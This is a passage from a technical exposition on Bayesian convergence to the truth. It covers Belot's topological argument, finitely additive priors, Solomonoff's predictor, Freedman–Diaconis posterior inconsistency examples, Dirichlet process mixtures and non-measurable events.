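- A set is *residual*, or co-meagre, if its complement is meagre. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that have it form a residual set.

By this standard, endless vacillation is typical. For every $k$, any finite record of tosses can be continued, with long runs of tails separated by heads, so that the agent's credence crosses 1/2 at least $k$ times. Later tosses cannot undo these crossings, so the set of sequences with fewer than $k$ crossings is nowhere dense. The set of sequences with only finitely many crossings is the union of these sets over all $k$, and is therefore meagre.

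Suppose two players build an infinite sequence of coin tosses by taking turns to add a finite block. A set of sequences is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that guarantees the finished sequence falls outside it. Here the second player can add, on each turn, a run of tails longer than any earlier run, followed by a head. The agent then never makes up its mind, whatever the first player does, so the sequences on which it does form a meagre set.

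### Whether the certainty is arrogant

Belot shows that if no finite record can settle whether $R$ is true, any method of guessing, Bayesian or not, fails on a residual set of sequences. He criticizes the Bayesian agent for having to assign probability zero to its own failure, not for failing. Someone might choose this prior as the best one available and still think there is some chance of getting a sequence on which it fails. Bayesianism counts that combination as incoherent and so, in Belot's words, forbids "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

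Belot uses the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, to answer the objection that rational agents should not have such a prior. Suppose each bit of data records which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to Saturn's centre, and an observer wants to know whether the record is periodic. The observer thinks the moon's motion is probably chaotic, but possibly periodic with a complicated pattern. Chaotic motion can match a periodic pattern for a long time, so it would be odd if rationality required the observer to treat some finite record as settling the question for good.

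The topological measure also has awkward results. By Belot's standard, an agent can do better by ignoring a live possibility than by taking it seriously. An agent that puts all its credence on fair tossing dismisses $R$ from the start, and it is wrong about $R$ only on the countably many sequences where $R$ is true. If it moves any credence to those sequences, it becomes a vacillating agent with a residual failure set.

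Nielsen and Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* mentions another example, which Belot suggested to them. The sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 form a meagre set, though the fair-coin measure gives them probability 1. A rule against being certain of a meagre event would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart therefore attribute a weaker premise to Belot, that an agent should sometimes be *allowed* to give positive probability to a residual failure set. They compare this premise with de Finetti's claim about the fair lottery.

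Even the weaker premise needs a reason to connect confidence with topological size. Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that no general principle connects them, because topology is about closeness and probability is about rational belief. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to this view. Without such a reason, Belot's argument shows that the agent's certainty has no outside guarantee, but not that it is irrational. Huttegger later offered a different reply in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), which restates convergence for finite samples.

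### Humility without countable additivity

Another way to answer Belot is to accept his premise and give up countable additivity. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, pointed out that the convergence theorems then no longer apply, so the agent can doubt that it will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart went further, proving that for any prior, some finitely additive function agrees with it about every finite record and gives probability 1 to every residual event, including every residual failure set.

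*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) objects that such agents are humble in name only. The paper distinguishes several ways in which a credence can fail to converge to the truth. The vacillating agent above repeatedly comes close to certainty in the truth and to certainty in a falsehood. The worst failure in the paper's classification is deception, in which the credence converges to certainty in a falsehood. According to Gong and colleagues, the agent in Elga's example gives probability 1 to being deceived about whether the long-run frequency of heads is 0.9.

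An agent whose prior is only finitely additive can converge on a false hypothesis. For example, the prior might have two halves. The first assigns every finite record the probability it would have if the coin landed heads 90 percent of the time, but assigns probability one to a long-run frequency of 0.1. The second half swaps the two frequencies. Finite additivity allows this because no finite record excludes any long-run frequency. If the true frequency is 0.9, a long record will be about 90 percent heads, which favours the first half, so the agent's probability that the frequency is 0.1 approaches one. The same reasoning leads the agent to 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.1.

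Gong and colleagues also find deception in a large class of priors that Nielsen and Stewart proposed. Suppose an agent puts 70 percent of the weight in its prior on a standard countably additive prior, such as the fair-coin measure. It puts the other 30 percent on a merely finitely additive function that assigns every event probability 0 or 1, and every residual event probability 1. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the frequency of heads keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The set of sequences where this happens is residual, but the standard prior gives it probability 0, so the agent's credence in $H$ is 0.3.

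For each length, the finitely additive part gives probability 1 to a single string, the beginning of one particular sequence. Once the data depart from that sequence, only the standard prior is left, and the agent's credence in $H$ drops to 0 for good. The agent gives probability 1 to such a departure, because both parts of its prior give the whole sequence probability 0. So the agent foresees that it will become certain that $H$ is false, while still giving $H$ a 30 percent chance.

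This is the same foregone conclusion as in Dubins's lottery, and an opponent can exploit it with a similar pair of trades. Gong and colleagues conclude that, after the departure, the agent acts on its certainty exactly as an agent without doubts would, despite its earlier 30 percent chance of being deceived.

An agent whose credences are not countably additive need not be deceived. In 2018, Jessica Cisewski and colleagues modified Elga's example so that the agent's credence in the frequency hypothesis stays at 1/2 whatever it observes. That agent is never falsely certain, but it also learns nothing about the question. Elga's reply to Belot still holds, since finitely additive Bayesianism does permit doubt about convergence. But in the examples so far, agents with that doubt also have a serious flaw, either foreseeable error or an inability to learn.

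### One exceptional event for every accuracy

Giving up countable additivity does not always prevent learning. Michael Nielsen's main theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a finitely additive agent to converge almost uniformly. Every event must have arbitrarily close approximations among the events that finitely many tosses settle, and the first time at which a credence crosses a given threshold must have a countably additive distribution. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof above rely on these properties.

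Step 4 also needs countable additivity, and neither condition provides it there. In September 2026, Khan and colleagues traced the error in Nielsen's proof to the order of its quantifiers. With $E$ for the exceptional event and $N$ for the deadline, the proof establishes the first of the following patterns, while almost-uniform convergence requires the second:

$$\forall\varepsilon\;\forall\delta\;\exists E\;\exists N \qquad\text{but not}\qquad \forall\varepsilon\;\exists E\;\forall\delta\;\exists N.$$

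The first pattern allows $E$ to depend on the accuracy $\delta$, while the second requires a single $E$ that works for every $\delta$. Step 4 derives the second pattern from the first for a countably additive agent, but the second may not follow from the first if the agent is merely finitely additive.

The agent in their counterexample divides its credence between two accounts of the tosses, say half to each. According to the first, heads comes up exactly once, on a toss chosen by a lottery that gives each whole number probability zero. The lottery is not uniform, because for each power of 2, the agent is certain that the chosen number is divisible by it.

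According to the second account, the first head comes at toss $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The tosses after it are fair with probability $\eta_k$ and all tails with probability $1-\eta_k$. The number $\eta_k$ is 1/2 when $k$ is odd, 1/3 when $k$ is divisible by 2 but not by 4, 1/4 when $k$ is divisible by 4 but not by 8, and so on.

When the first head lands at toss $k$, the agent's credence that heads comes up at least twice is exactly $\eta_k$, because the first account gave a first head at that particular toss probability zero. If no more heads come, the agent's error at toss $k$ is $\eta_k$. This error shrinks towards zero as the tails accumulate, and Khan and colleagues prove that the agent converges almost surely on every hypothesis.

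For any single accuracy, the agent can also set a deadline at little risk. If it wants errors below 1 percent, it relies on being certain, under the first account, that $k$ is divisible by a very large power of 2. But a single timetable for all accuracies would require a set of tosses along which $\eta_k$ tends to zero. Such a set can contain only finitely many odd numbers, only finitely many numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so on. Every such set has probability zero under the agent's lottery. Any exceptional event that works for all accuracies at once therefore has probability at least 1/2.

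The failure depends on the choice of $\eta_k$, not on finite additivity as such. If $\eta_k$ tends to zero in the ordinary way, the agent converges almost uniformly, though it is still merely finitely additive. Almost-sure convergence on every hypothesis therefore does not prove that an agent is countably additive. It is still unknown whether Nielsen's two conditions always imply almost-sure convergence, or what must be added to them to guarantee almost-uniform convergence.

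### Which hypotheses cause the trouble

In standard countably additive theory, Belot's problem arises only for hypotheses of a certain complexity. Zaffora Blando classifies these hypotheses for agents whose priors give positive probability to every finite record (*full support*).

An agent with full support converges to the truth on every sequence if a fixed number of tosses will settle the hypothesis. It converges on a residual set if finite data can verify the hypothesis ("heads comes up at some point") or refute it ("heads never comes up"). The same holds if some method is sure to settle on the right answer after finitely many changes of mind, as with "heads comes up exactly once". In all these cases, the sequences on which some finite record settles the question form a residual set. After that record, the agent correctly has credence 1 or 0.

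$R$ is one level more complex. No finite record settles it on any sequence, so this argument does not apply. Full support does not guarantee failure for $R$, since the agent that dismisses $R$ fails only on a countable set. But Zaffora Blando proves that for every prior with full support whose probabilities a computer can calculate, there is a hypothesis at this level, and at each higher one, for which the prior succeeds only on a meagre set.

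Her example is the hypothesis that the sequence is random in the sense Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966. A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets $U_1, U_2, \ldots$, where a single program lists the cylinders that make up each set and $U_n$ has probability at most $2^{-n}$. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every $U_n$. For example, if the coin is fair and $U_n$ contains the sequences with tails on the first $n$ even tosses, then a sequence with tails on every even toss fails. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* for a given probability function if it passes every such test.

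There are only countably many programs, so the sequences that fail some test have total probability zero. The agent is therefore certain from the start that its data will be random, and no finite record changes this. It is right only on the random sequences, which form a meagre set.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Martin-Löf randomness also makes it possible to ask whether a predictor succeeds on every sequence that looks like a typical product of its source, instead of merely with probability one. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed a predictor in the 1960s for which the answer turned out to be surprising. It is a mixture

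$$M(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

where $x$ is a finite string, each $w_\nu$ is a positive weight, and $\nu$ ranges over all the sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Some of these sources may stop producing data, so their probabilities can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call them *semimeasures*. The mixture includes every computable probability measure.

Suppose a computable measure $\mu$ generates the tosses. Since $M(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every string, the logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of one term per toss, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error of $M$'s prediction for that toss. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the tosses before toss $t$, we get

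$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\big(M(\text{heads}\mid x_{<t})-\mu(\text{heads}\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

If the true source has weight 1/1000, the sum is at most about 3.45, so the expected number of tosses on which $M$ is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most about 345.

The errors therefore tend to zero with probability 1. In one respect this is better than Lévy's theorem, because the probability is that of the true source rather than the predictor's. But the errors could still fail to tend to zero on some sequences that are random for that source.

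A sequence is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ exactly when the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$ stays below some fixed bound along it, and the ratio never falls below $w_\mu$. These bounds gave good reason to expect $M$'s predictions to converge to $\mu$'s on every such sequence, but they do not force the ratio to converge. If it keeps jumping between 1 and 2, for example, the probability $M$ assigns to the next symbol differs from $\mu$'s by a factor of two at every jump.

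In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that a universal predictor can fail to converge on an individual random sequence. They chose a random sequence that a program can approximate in stages, built a semimeasure that predicts badly along it, and mixed that semimeasure with an ordinary universal predictor. The mixture is still universal, but its predictions do not converge on the chosen sequence. Tor Lattimore and Hutter settled the remaining question of whether better weights would solve the problem in 2013, when they proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence.

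Hutter and Muchnik also found a predictor that succeeds on every random sequence. A mixture of only the computable measures would do so, but no program can approximate it, because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Their predictor starts from the semimeasures and sets a component to zero at any length where its probabilities for all strings of that length add up to too much less than 1. The allowed shortfall shrinks as the length grows, so a component that permanently loses some of its probability drops out at some finite length. On every random sequence, the predictions converge to those of the mixture of computable measures, and so to those of the true source.

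The modified predictor is no longer universal in the original sense, because it does not give weight to every semimeasure. The bound on total error still applies to it, with its own weights in place of Solomonoff's, because it gives weight to every computable measure. An agent that cares only about expected error gains nothing from the change itself, because the random sequences on which Solomonoff's predictor fails have probability zero under the true source.

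## Open-minded priors that converge to a false answer

Solomonoff's predictor learns because it gives every computable source a positive weight of its own. An agent that considers every possible bias of a coin cannot give each bias positive weight, because there are uncountably many. It can still avoid ruling any bias out, in a weaker sense, by giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of each one, however small the neighbourhood. Every bias is then in the prior's *support*, the set of candidates whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability.

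People often say that data will correct any prior of this kind. In statistical terms, they claim that the posterior is *consistent* at every candidate in the support. This means that if a candidate generates the data, the posterior concentrates on every neighbourhood of that candidate with probability 1 under the true source, not under the agent's own prior.

For a coin or an ordinary die, the claim is a theorem. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proved that when observations can take only finitely many values, the posterior is consistent at exactly the candidates in the support. Suppose a die has landed on face $i$ in a fraction $p_i$ of $n$ throws. Compared with the best-fitting probabilities $p$, a candidate $\theta$ has likelihood

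$$e^{-nD(p,\theta)},\qquad D(p,\theta)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{\theta_i}.$$

$D$ is close to 0 when $\theta$ is close to $p$, and stays above some fixed positive number otherwise. The advantage of the nearby candidates therefore grows exponentially with $n$, so they eventually dominate the posterior if their prior probability is positive, however small. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (Persi Diaconis and Freedman, 1990) gives bounds that even hold for every sequence of throws, if the prior gives enough probability to all reasonable sets of candidates.

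### A die with infinitely many faces

The claim fails once the die has a face for every whole number. Two candidates now count as close if they give nearly the same probabilities to the faces from 1 to $k$, for some large $k$, so a neighbourhood places almost no constraint on the faces beyond $k$. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes an example from Freedman's 1963 paper. Each observation is the number of tosses needed to get the first head from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, so the data follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. This distribution is in the prior's support, but the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

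A simplified prior shows how this can happen. It puts half its probability on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 and spreads the other half over truncated versions of the true distribution. Each truncated version $T_m$ is the true distribution conditional on a result of at most $m$, and its weight is proportional to $e^{-2^m}$. As $m$ grows, $T_m$ approaches the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability.

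A single result above $m$ refutes $T_m$. After 1,000 draws, the largest result is typically about 25, and the versions not yet refuted have a combined prior weight of roughly $e^{-33{,}000{,}000}$. Each draw also counts against the false distribution, by a factor of 9 on average, but over 1,000 draws this comes to only about $e^{-2200}$. The agent is therefore almost certain of the false distribution. More data make it more certain, because the combined prior weight of the unrefuted versions shrinks much faster than $9^{-n}$. The agent ends up certain that the number 1 has probability 3/4, although it has come up in only a quarter of the draws.

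Freedman proved that if the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many faces, then for any false distribution, some prior has the truth in its support but a posterior that converges to the false distribution. He blamed priors with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails". Any finite set of data covers only finitely many faces, and the prior determines what the agent infers about the rest.

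### Measuring closeness by the data

Each $T_m$ with large $m$ is close to the truth, but the data will eventually refute it. Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that excludes such cases. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity $D$ above, which for densities is

$$\mathrm{KL}(f_\star,f)=\int f_\star\ln\frac{f_\star}{f}.$$

This is the average rate at which data from the true density $f_\star$ count against $f$. Schwartz's condition requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of candidates with divergence below $\delta$, for every $\delta>0$. The posterior then concentrates on every *weak* neighbourhood of the truth, as Bariletto and Walker (2025) explain in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*. For data on a line, this means its probabilities for intervals converge to the true ones.

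The proof compares two exponential rates. Candidates with divergence below $\delta$ lose likelihood no faster than about $e^{-\delta n}$. A statistical test can separate the truth from all candidates outside a given weak neighbourhood with an error that shrinks like $e^{-rn}$ for some positive $r$, and the combined weight of those candidates shrinks at a similar rate. Since $\delta$ can be chosen smaller than $r$, the candidates with divergence below $\delta$ eventually outweigh those outside the neighbourhood. The prior in the simplified example violates the condition because the divergence from the truth is infinite for every $T_m$ and $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, for the false distribution.

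Such a failure can occur even with a single parameter. *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gives an example with a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1/2. At $\theta=0$ the density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. For a small positive $\theta$ it is almost uniform, except that it nearly vanishes between 0 and $\theta$, where its value at the point $z$ is $e^{-1/(z+\theta^2)}$. An observation from the uniform density falls between 0 and $\theta$ with probability $\theta$, and then lowers the log-likelihood of that $\theta$ by $1/(z+\theta^2)$, which is between about $1/\theta$ and $1/\theta^2$. The average reduction per observation is about $\ln(1/\theta)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0.

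If the truth is $\theta=0$, the posterior from a uniform prior on $\theta$ converges to it. After $n$ observations, the stretch is probably still empty if $\theta$ is well below $1/n$, and the uniform prior gives such values enough probability. A prior that thins out too quickly towards zero gives them too little, and its estimates stay away from the truth. The two priors have the same support, so the result depends on how much probability lies near the truth. Schwartz's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since the uniform prior converges to the truth despite violating it.

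### What Doob's theorem guarantees

All of this is compatible with a general theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. If different candidates give the data different distributions, and some mild technical conditions hold, then the posterior is consistent at every candidate outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

The proof starts with a candidate drawn from the prior and an infinite sequence of data drawn from that candidate. By the law of large numbers, the full sequence determines the probability of every relevant event, and therefore the candidate. Lévy's theorem then implies that the agent's credences about the candidate converge to the truth with probability 1 over both draws. That probability would be less than 1 if the posterior were inconsistent on a set of candidates with positive prior probability.

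In the simplified example, the exceptional set contains the true distribution. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution but none to the distribution itself. Jeffrey Miller's *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) mentions a more extreme case raised by critics, in which the prior puts all its probability on a single point. The agent that was sure its coin had a one-third chance of heads had a prior of this kind. Miller still considers the theorem an easy way to show that many practical models are consistent almost everywhere.

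The theorem does not identify the exceptional candidates, as Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) point out in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use algorithmic randomness to give a partial answer in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*. A Schnorr test is a Martin-Löf test in which a program can also calculate the probability of each set $U_n$. If the prior is computable and certain conditions hold, as they do for the ordinary coin model, a candidate that passes every such test is consistent in a slightly restricted sense that considers only hypotheses with computable prior probabilities.

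These are the candidates that look like typical draws from the prior. A distribution that a program can calculate, such as the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, is never among them unless the prior gives it positive probability. The guarantee therefore leaves out many distributions that scientists would think to write down. For the infinite die, Huttegger and colleagues show that any prior and any truth can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a computable prior and a computable truth for which the posterior does not converge to that computable truth.

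Freedman proved in 1965 that failure is typical in the topological sense. Among all pairs of a prior and a true distribution for the infinite die, the consistent pairs form a meagre set. The statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that this theorem "still remains adequately unanswered". But, as with Belot's argument from typicality, it is unclear why topological size should guide an agent's choice of prior. Diaconis and Freedman also describe how to approximate any prior by one that is consistent everywhere. The agent freely chooses its opinions about finitely many faces, and a safe rule determines the rest.

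### Dirichlet priors and the location problem

The safe rule, called *stick-breaking*, divides a stick of length 1, representing the total probability. It breaks off a random fraction for face 1, a random fraction of what remains for face 2, and so on, with the fractions chosen independently. The resulting *tail-free* priors avoid the bias that Freedman identified and are consistent at every distribution on the whole numbers.

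The best-known tail-free priors are *Dirichlet priors*, which Thomas Ferguson developed for general spaces in 1973. A Dirichlet prior has a base measure $\alpha$, which combines a best guess at the distribution with a weight for that guess. If we divide the space into sets $A_1,\ldots,A_k$, their unknown probabilities follow the standard Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha(A_1),\ldots,\alpha(A_k)$. An agent with this prior treats each new observation as either a repeat of an earlier value or a fresh draw from the best-guess distribution.

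Small changes to a tail-free prior can make it inconsistent. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that this can happen when a tail-free prior is mixed with a lump of probability on one distribution. Such mixtures resemble the priors that Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing a hypothesis.

The 1986 paper applies a Dirichlet prior to a common problem, estimating a location $\theta$ from measurements $X_i=\theta+\varepsilon_i$. The agent knows only that the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from some distribution that is symmetric about zero. It has a normal prior for $\theta$ and a symmetrized Dirichlet prior for the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior's base is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails and density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$.

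When the errors have a continuous density, no two measurements are equal. Apart from a complication about errors that mirror each other, the agent must then treat every error as a fresh draw from the Cauchy base, however many errors it has already seen. Its posterior density for $\theta$ is proportional to the prior density times

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{1+(X_i-\theta)^2}\;\approx\;e^{-nH(\theta)},\qquad H(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\ln\!\big(1+(X-\theta)^2\big)\big].$$

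However, the agent also gives some weight to the midpoint of each pair of measurements, because the two errors would then be equal in size and opposite in sign. Diaconis and Freedman show that for some error densities this weight does not matter in the long run.

Suppose the true location is 0 and the errors are close to $-a$ or $+a$, with equal probability. Treating them as exactly $\pm a$ gives

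$$H(\theta)=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(\big[1+(a-\theta)^2\big]\big[1+(a+\theta)^2\big]\Big)=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(\big[\theta^2-(a^2-1)\big]^2+4a^2\Big).$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, this is smallest when $\theta^2=a^2-1$, so the posterior concentrates near $\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$. For $a=2$, these points are about $\pm1.73$. The expression inside the logarithm is 16 there and 25 at the true location, so each measurement lowers the truth's likelihood relative to the false answers by a factor of $\sqrt{25/16}=1.25$ on average. After 100 measurements, the agent thinks the truth is about 5 billion times less likely than the better-supported false answer.

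Chance determines which of the two false answers the agent favors. Each additional measurement near $+2$ multiplies the odds on $+1.73$ against $-1.73$ by about 14, and each one near $-2$ divides them by the same factor. The favored answer keeps changing forever, and the agent's estimate swings between the two. The average of the measurements, by contrast, converges to 0.

The density in the published theorem is smooth and has its highest peak at 0, but two lower peaks near $\pm a$ cause the failure. The same failure can occur with any Student $t$-distribution as the base. A normal base avoids it because $H(\theta)$ then depends on the average squared error, which is smallest at the true location.

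A Dirichlet prior is certain that the distribution is discrete, so one could object that it ruled out a smooth density from the start. But the prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the smooth density, so the density is in its support. Diaconis and Freedman add that after any failure, one can find some qualitative feature that separates the distribution that caused it from a set with prior probability 1. The discreteness does explain why Schwartz's theorem does not apply here, since the divergence from a smooth density to any discrete distribution is infinite.

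### When the answer depends on the notion of closeness

Even Schwartz's condition guarantees only that the agent gets the probabilities of intervals right. In 1988 Andrew Barron found an example where the agent does this but is still wrong about the density. The true density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Half the prior probability goes to a family of smooth densities, some with arbitrarily small divergence from the truth, so the condition holds. The other half goes to jagged densities. For each positive integer $N$, the interval is divided into $2N^2$ equal pieces, and a jagged density equals 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Each $N$ has weight proportional to $1/N^2$, shared equally among all ways of choosing the pieces where the density is 2.

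Among the jagged densities with $N$ larger than the number of observations $n$, roughly one in $2^n$ is positive at every observed point, and each of these has $2^n$ times the likelihood of the uniform density. These factors cancel, so the jagged densities keep a total weight of about $1/n$. The prior gives little probability to smooth densities very close to the truth, and their total weight repeatedly falls to about $e^{-2\sqrt n}$. At $n=10{,}000$, the weight would be about $1/10{,}000$ for the jagged densities and $e^{-200}$ for the smooth ones. The agent therefore becomes almost certain, infinitely often, that the density is jagged.

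The surviving jagged densities have very narrow pieces, so they give every interval nearly the right probability. But each one's *Hellinger distance* from the uniform density, the square root of $\int(\sqrt f-\sqrt g)^2$, stays at about 0.77, out of a maximum of about 1.41. The agent is almost certain that half of the points cannot occur but does not know which half. Its forecasts of the next observation average over the possible halves, so they can still be close to uniform.

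Bariletto and Walker report that Barron's example is still the only known case in which Hellinger consistency fails under Schwartz's condition. They show that Barron's posterior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform one. Their main theorem concerns models in which the posterior does not favour densities that outperform the truth by more than a fixed factor per observation. In such a model, consistency fails only if the posterior repeatedly favours densities whose likelihood after $n$ observations exceeds that of the truth by a factor of about $e^{\gamma n}$, for some positive $\gamma$. The prior probability of those densities must then be about $e^{-\gamma n}$. In Barron's example, $e^\gamma$ is 2.

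Bariletto and Walker conclude that only someone who already knew the true distribution could build such a prior. The theorem supports this but does not prove it, because a prior can meet a necessary condition by accident. They also discuss a simpler family, with densities proportional to $1+\cos(\theta x)$. The uniform density corresponds to $\theta=0$, but very large values of $\theta$ also approximate it through rapid oscillation. Reassuringly, mild conditions on the prior for large $\theta$ are enough to prevent failure. This reassurance does not extend to the infinite die or the location problem, where the priors violate Schwartz's condition.

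### Counting groups

A less contrived failure occurs when researchers use a Dirichlet prior to count the groups in their data. In a mixture model, each observation comes from one of several components, such as bell curves with different centres. Biologists have used Dirichlet process mixtures to cluster gene expression profiles and to infer population structure. Researchers usually take the posterior for the number of clusters as an estimate of the number of components.

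Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, applied a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with the correct variance to data from a single standard normal distribution. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster tends to 0.

This happens because the model barely penalizes small extra clusters. In the standard version, the prior probability that all $n$ observations form one cluster is $1/n$. The probability that exactly one observation stands alone and the rest form a cluster is $1/(n-1)$, which is almost the same. Both possibilities also fit the data about equally well, since one observation fits nearly as well in a cluster of its own. The possibility of one observation standing alone is enough to keep the posterior probability of a single cluster below about 0.74 in the limit. Small clusters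 of two, three or more observations add further weight to the alternatives, roughly in proportion to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit.

The same posterior does converge to the correct density, because superfluous components can have tiny weights. The prior is open-minded about the density but not about the number of components, because it assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of components. With a small technical change, such models are consistent almost everywhere for both the density and the number of components, and they are about as easy to compute.

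### Replies from Bayesians

Diaconis and Freedman describe the usual reaction to the 1963 example as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They chose the location problem partly to answer this objection, because a practising Bayesian, S. R. Dalal, had proposed that kind of prior for such problems. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) shows that the choice between ordinary-looking priors can determine whether estimates are consistent. The unknown is a function of infinitely many yes-or-no variables, and the prior is a mixture of priors on functions of the first $k$ variables. If the priors in the mixture are standard normal, the estimates are consistent for every function, but if they are flat, "inconsistency is the rule".

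Another reply is that an agent has no reason to worry about a set to which it gives probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman accept this for anyone who really has a sharp prior, but they think most statisticians have only rough opinions and choose the details of their priors for convenience. This does no harm with few parameters, but they warn that with many, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". An idealized reasoner has a sharp prior by definition, so the reply works better for it than for the statisticians who use it as a model.

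Even so, such an agent's inconsistency matters to other agents. Diaconis and Freedman proved that, under continuity conditions, a posterior is consistent exactly when every other coherent Bayesian is certain that the two agents' forecasts will come to agree. They also suggest a test based on I. J. Good's "device of imaginary results", in which an agent generates imaginary data before using a prior, calculates the posterior and asks whether it is a reasonable response. In the location problem, data with peaks near $\pm2$ would reveal the fault. Wasserman favours the more general policy of using Bayesian methods that perform well under repeated sampling, but he considers it "frequentist inference in Bayesian clothing".

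The LessWrong post *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* describes how its writer "largely dismissed" the inconsistency results as "mathematical pathologies" until a different example on Wasserman's blog proved harder to ignore. In the simplified infinite-die example, the agent starts with a positive probability for the true claim that the chance of a 1 is between 0.2 and 0.3, yet becomes certain that the claim is false. Asking only about ranges removes the problem for a coin's bias but not for this die, so the common defence that a Bayesian cannot be expected to learn an exact value with prior probability zero fails here.

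## Events that can have no probability

In finite problems, an ideal agent can have a credence in every proposition. With infinitely many possibilities, a proposition can be true or false in each one and still have no probability that fits the agent's other beliefs. The agent must then leave the proposition without a credence, give up one of those beliefs, or have a credence that is not a single number.

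### The spinner and the lamp

Suppose a pointer spins and stops at a random point on the rim of a disc, and the rim has length 1. The agent considers the spinner fair, so rotating a set of points around the rim never changes the probability that the pointer stops in it. The probability that the pointer stops in a given arc therefore equals the arc's length.

Vitali's construction of a set with no length also works on the rim, where it picks a set of points $V$. Rotating $V$ by every rational fraction of a turn produces a countable list of sets, and the pointer must stop in exactly one of them. As with the coin-toss sequences, no probability for $V$ satisfies both fairness and countable additivity. An agent that gives up countable additivity can assign $V$ probability 0, but it then treats the list of sets as a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets.

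Even a set with no length has an *inner measure* and an *outer measure*:

$$P_*(A)=\sup\{P(B):B\subseteq A\},\qquad P^*(A)=\inf\{P(B):B\supseteq A\},$$

where $B$ ranges over the measurable sets. They approximate $A$ from inside and from outside, and $A$ is measurable when they are equal. The inner measure of $V$ is 0, because a part of $V$ with positive length would have infinitely many separate copies of that length around the rim. Its outer measure depends on the picks and can be any positive number up to 1.

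The bounds given by a non-measurable set's inner and outer measures are informative. Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that some non-measurable sets have bounds of 0.25 and 0.75, and others 0 and 0.0001. A ticket that pays 1 dollar if the outcome falls in a set with an outer measure of 0.0001 is worth at most a hundredth of a cent, because measurable sets of about that length contain the set.

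For the most extreme non-measurable sets, the bounds on probability are 0 and 1. Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?* (2024), imagines that God has blessed the points of such a set and added a lamp that lights if and only if the spinner's pointer stops on a blessed point. Anyone can see whether the lamp is on, but knowing that the spinner is fair gives the agent no reason to prefer any particular credence that it will light.

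### Savage's domain and the continuum hypothesis

Savage required a probability for every set of states, so his agent must have a credence about the lamp. He did not require countable additivity, partly because he believed that no countably additive function extends length to all sets of points. He relied on a theorem that Stanisław Ulam published in 1930. Applying the theorem to the points of a line requires the continuum hypothesis, which holds that every infinite set of points on a line is either countable or as large as the whole line.

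Under that hypothesis and the axiom of choice, we can order the points of the rim so that each point has only countably many predecessors. For each point $x$, we label its predecessors with different whole numbers, and we let $A(n,y)$ be the set of points $x$ whose predecessor $y$ has label $n$. We then suppose that a countably additive function gives every set of points a probability and every single point probability 0.

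1. For a given $y$, the sets $A(1,y), A(2,y),\ldots$ together contain all but countably many points. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is positive.
2. There are uncountably many points $y$ but only countably many labels. Some label $n$ therefore gives $A(n,y)$ positive probability for uncountably many $y$.
3. For that $n$, the sets $A(n,y)$ do not overlap, because no two predecessors of $x$ share a label. But at most $k$ non-overlapping events can each have probability $1/k$ or more, so only countably many can have positive probability.

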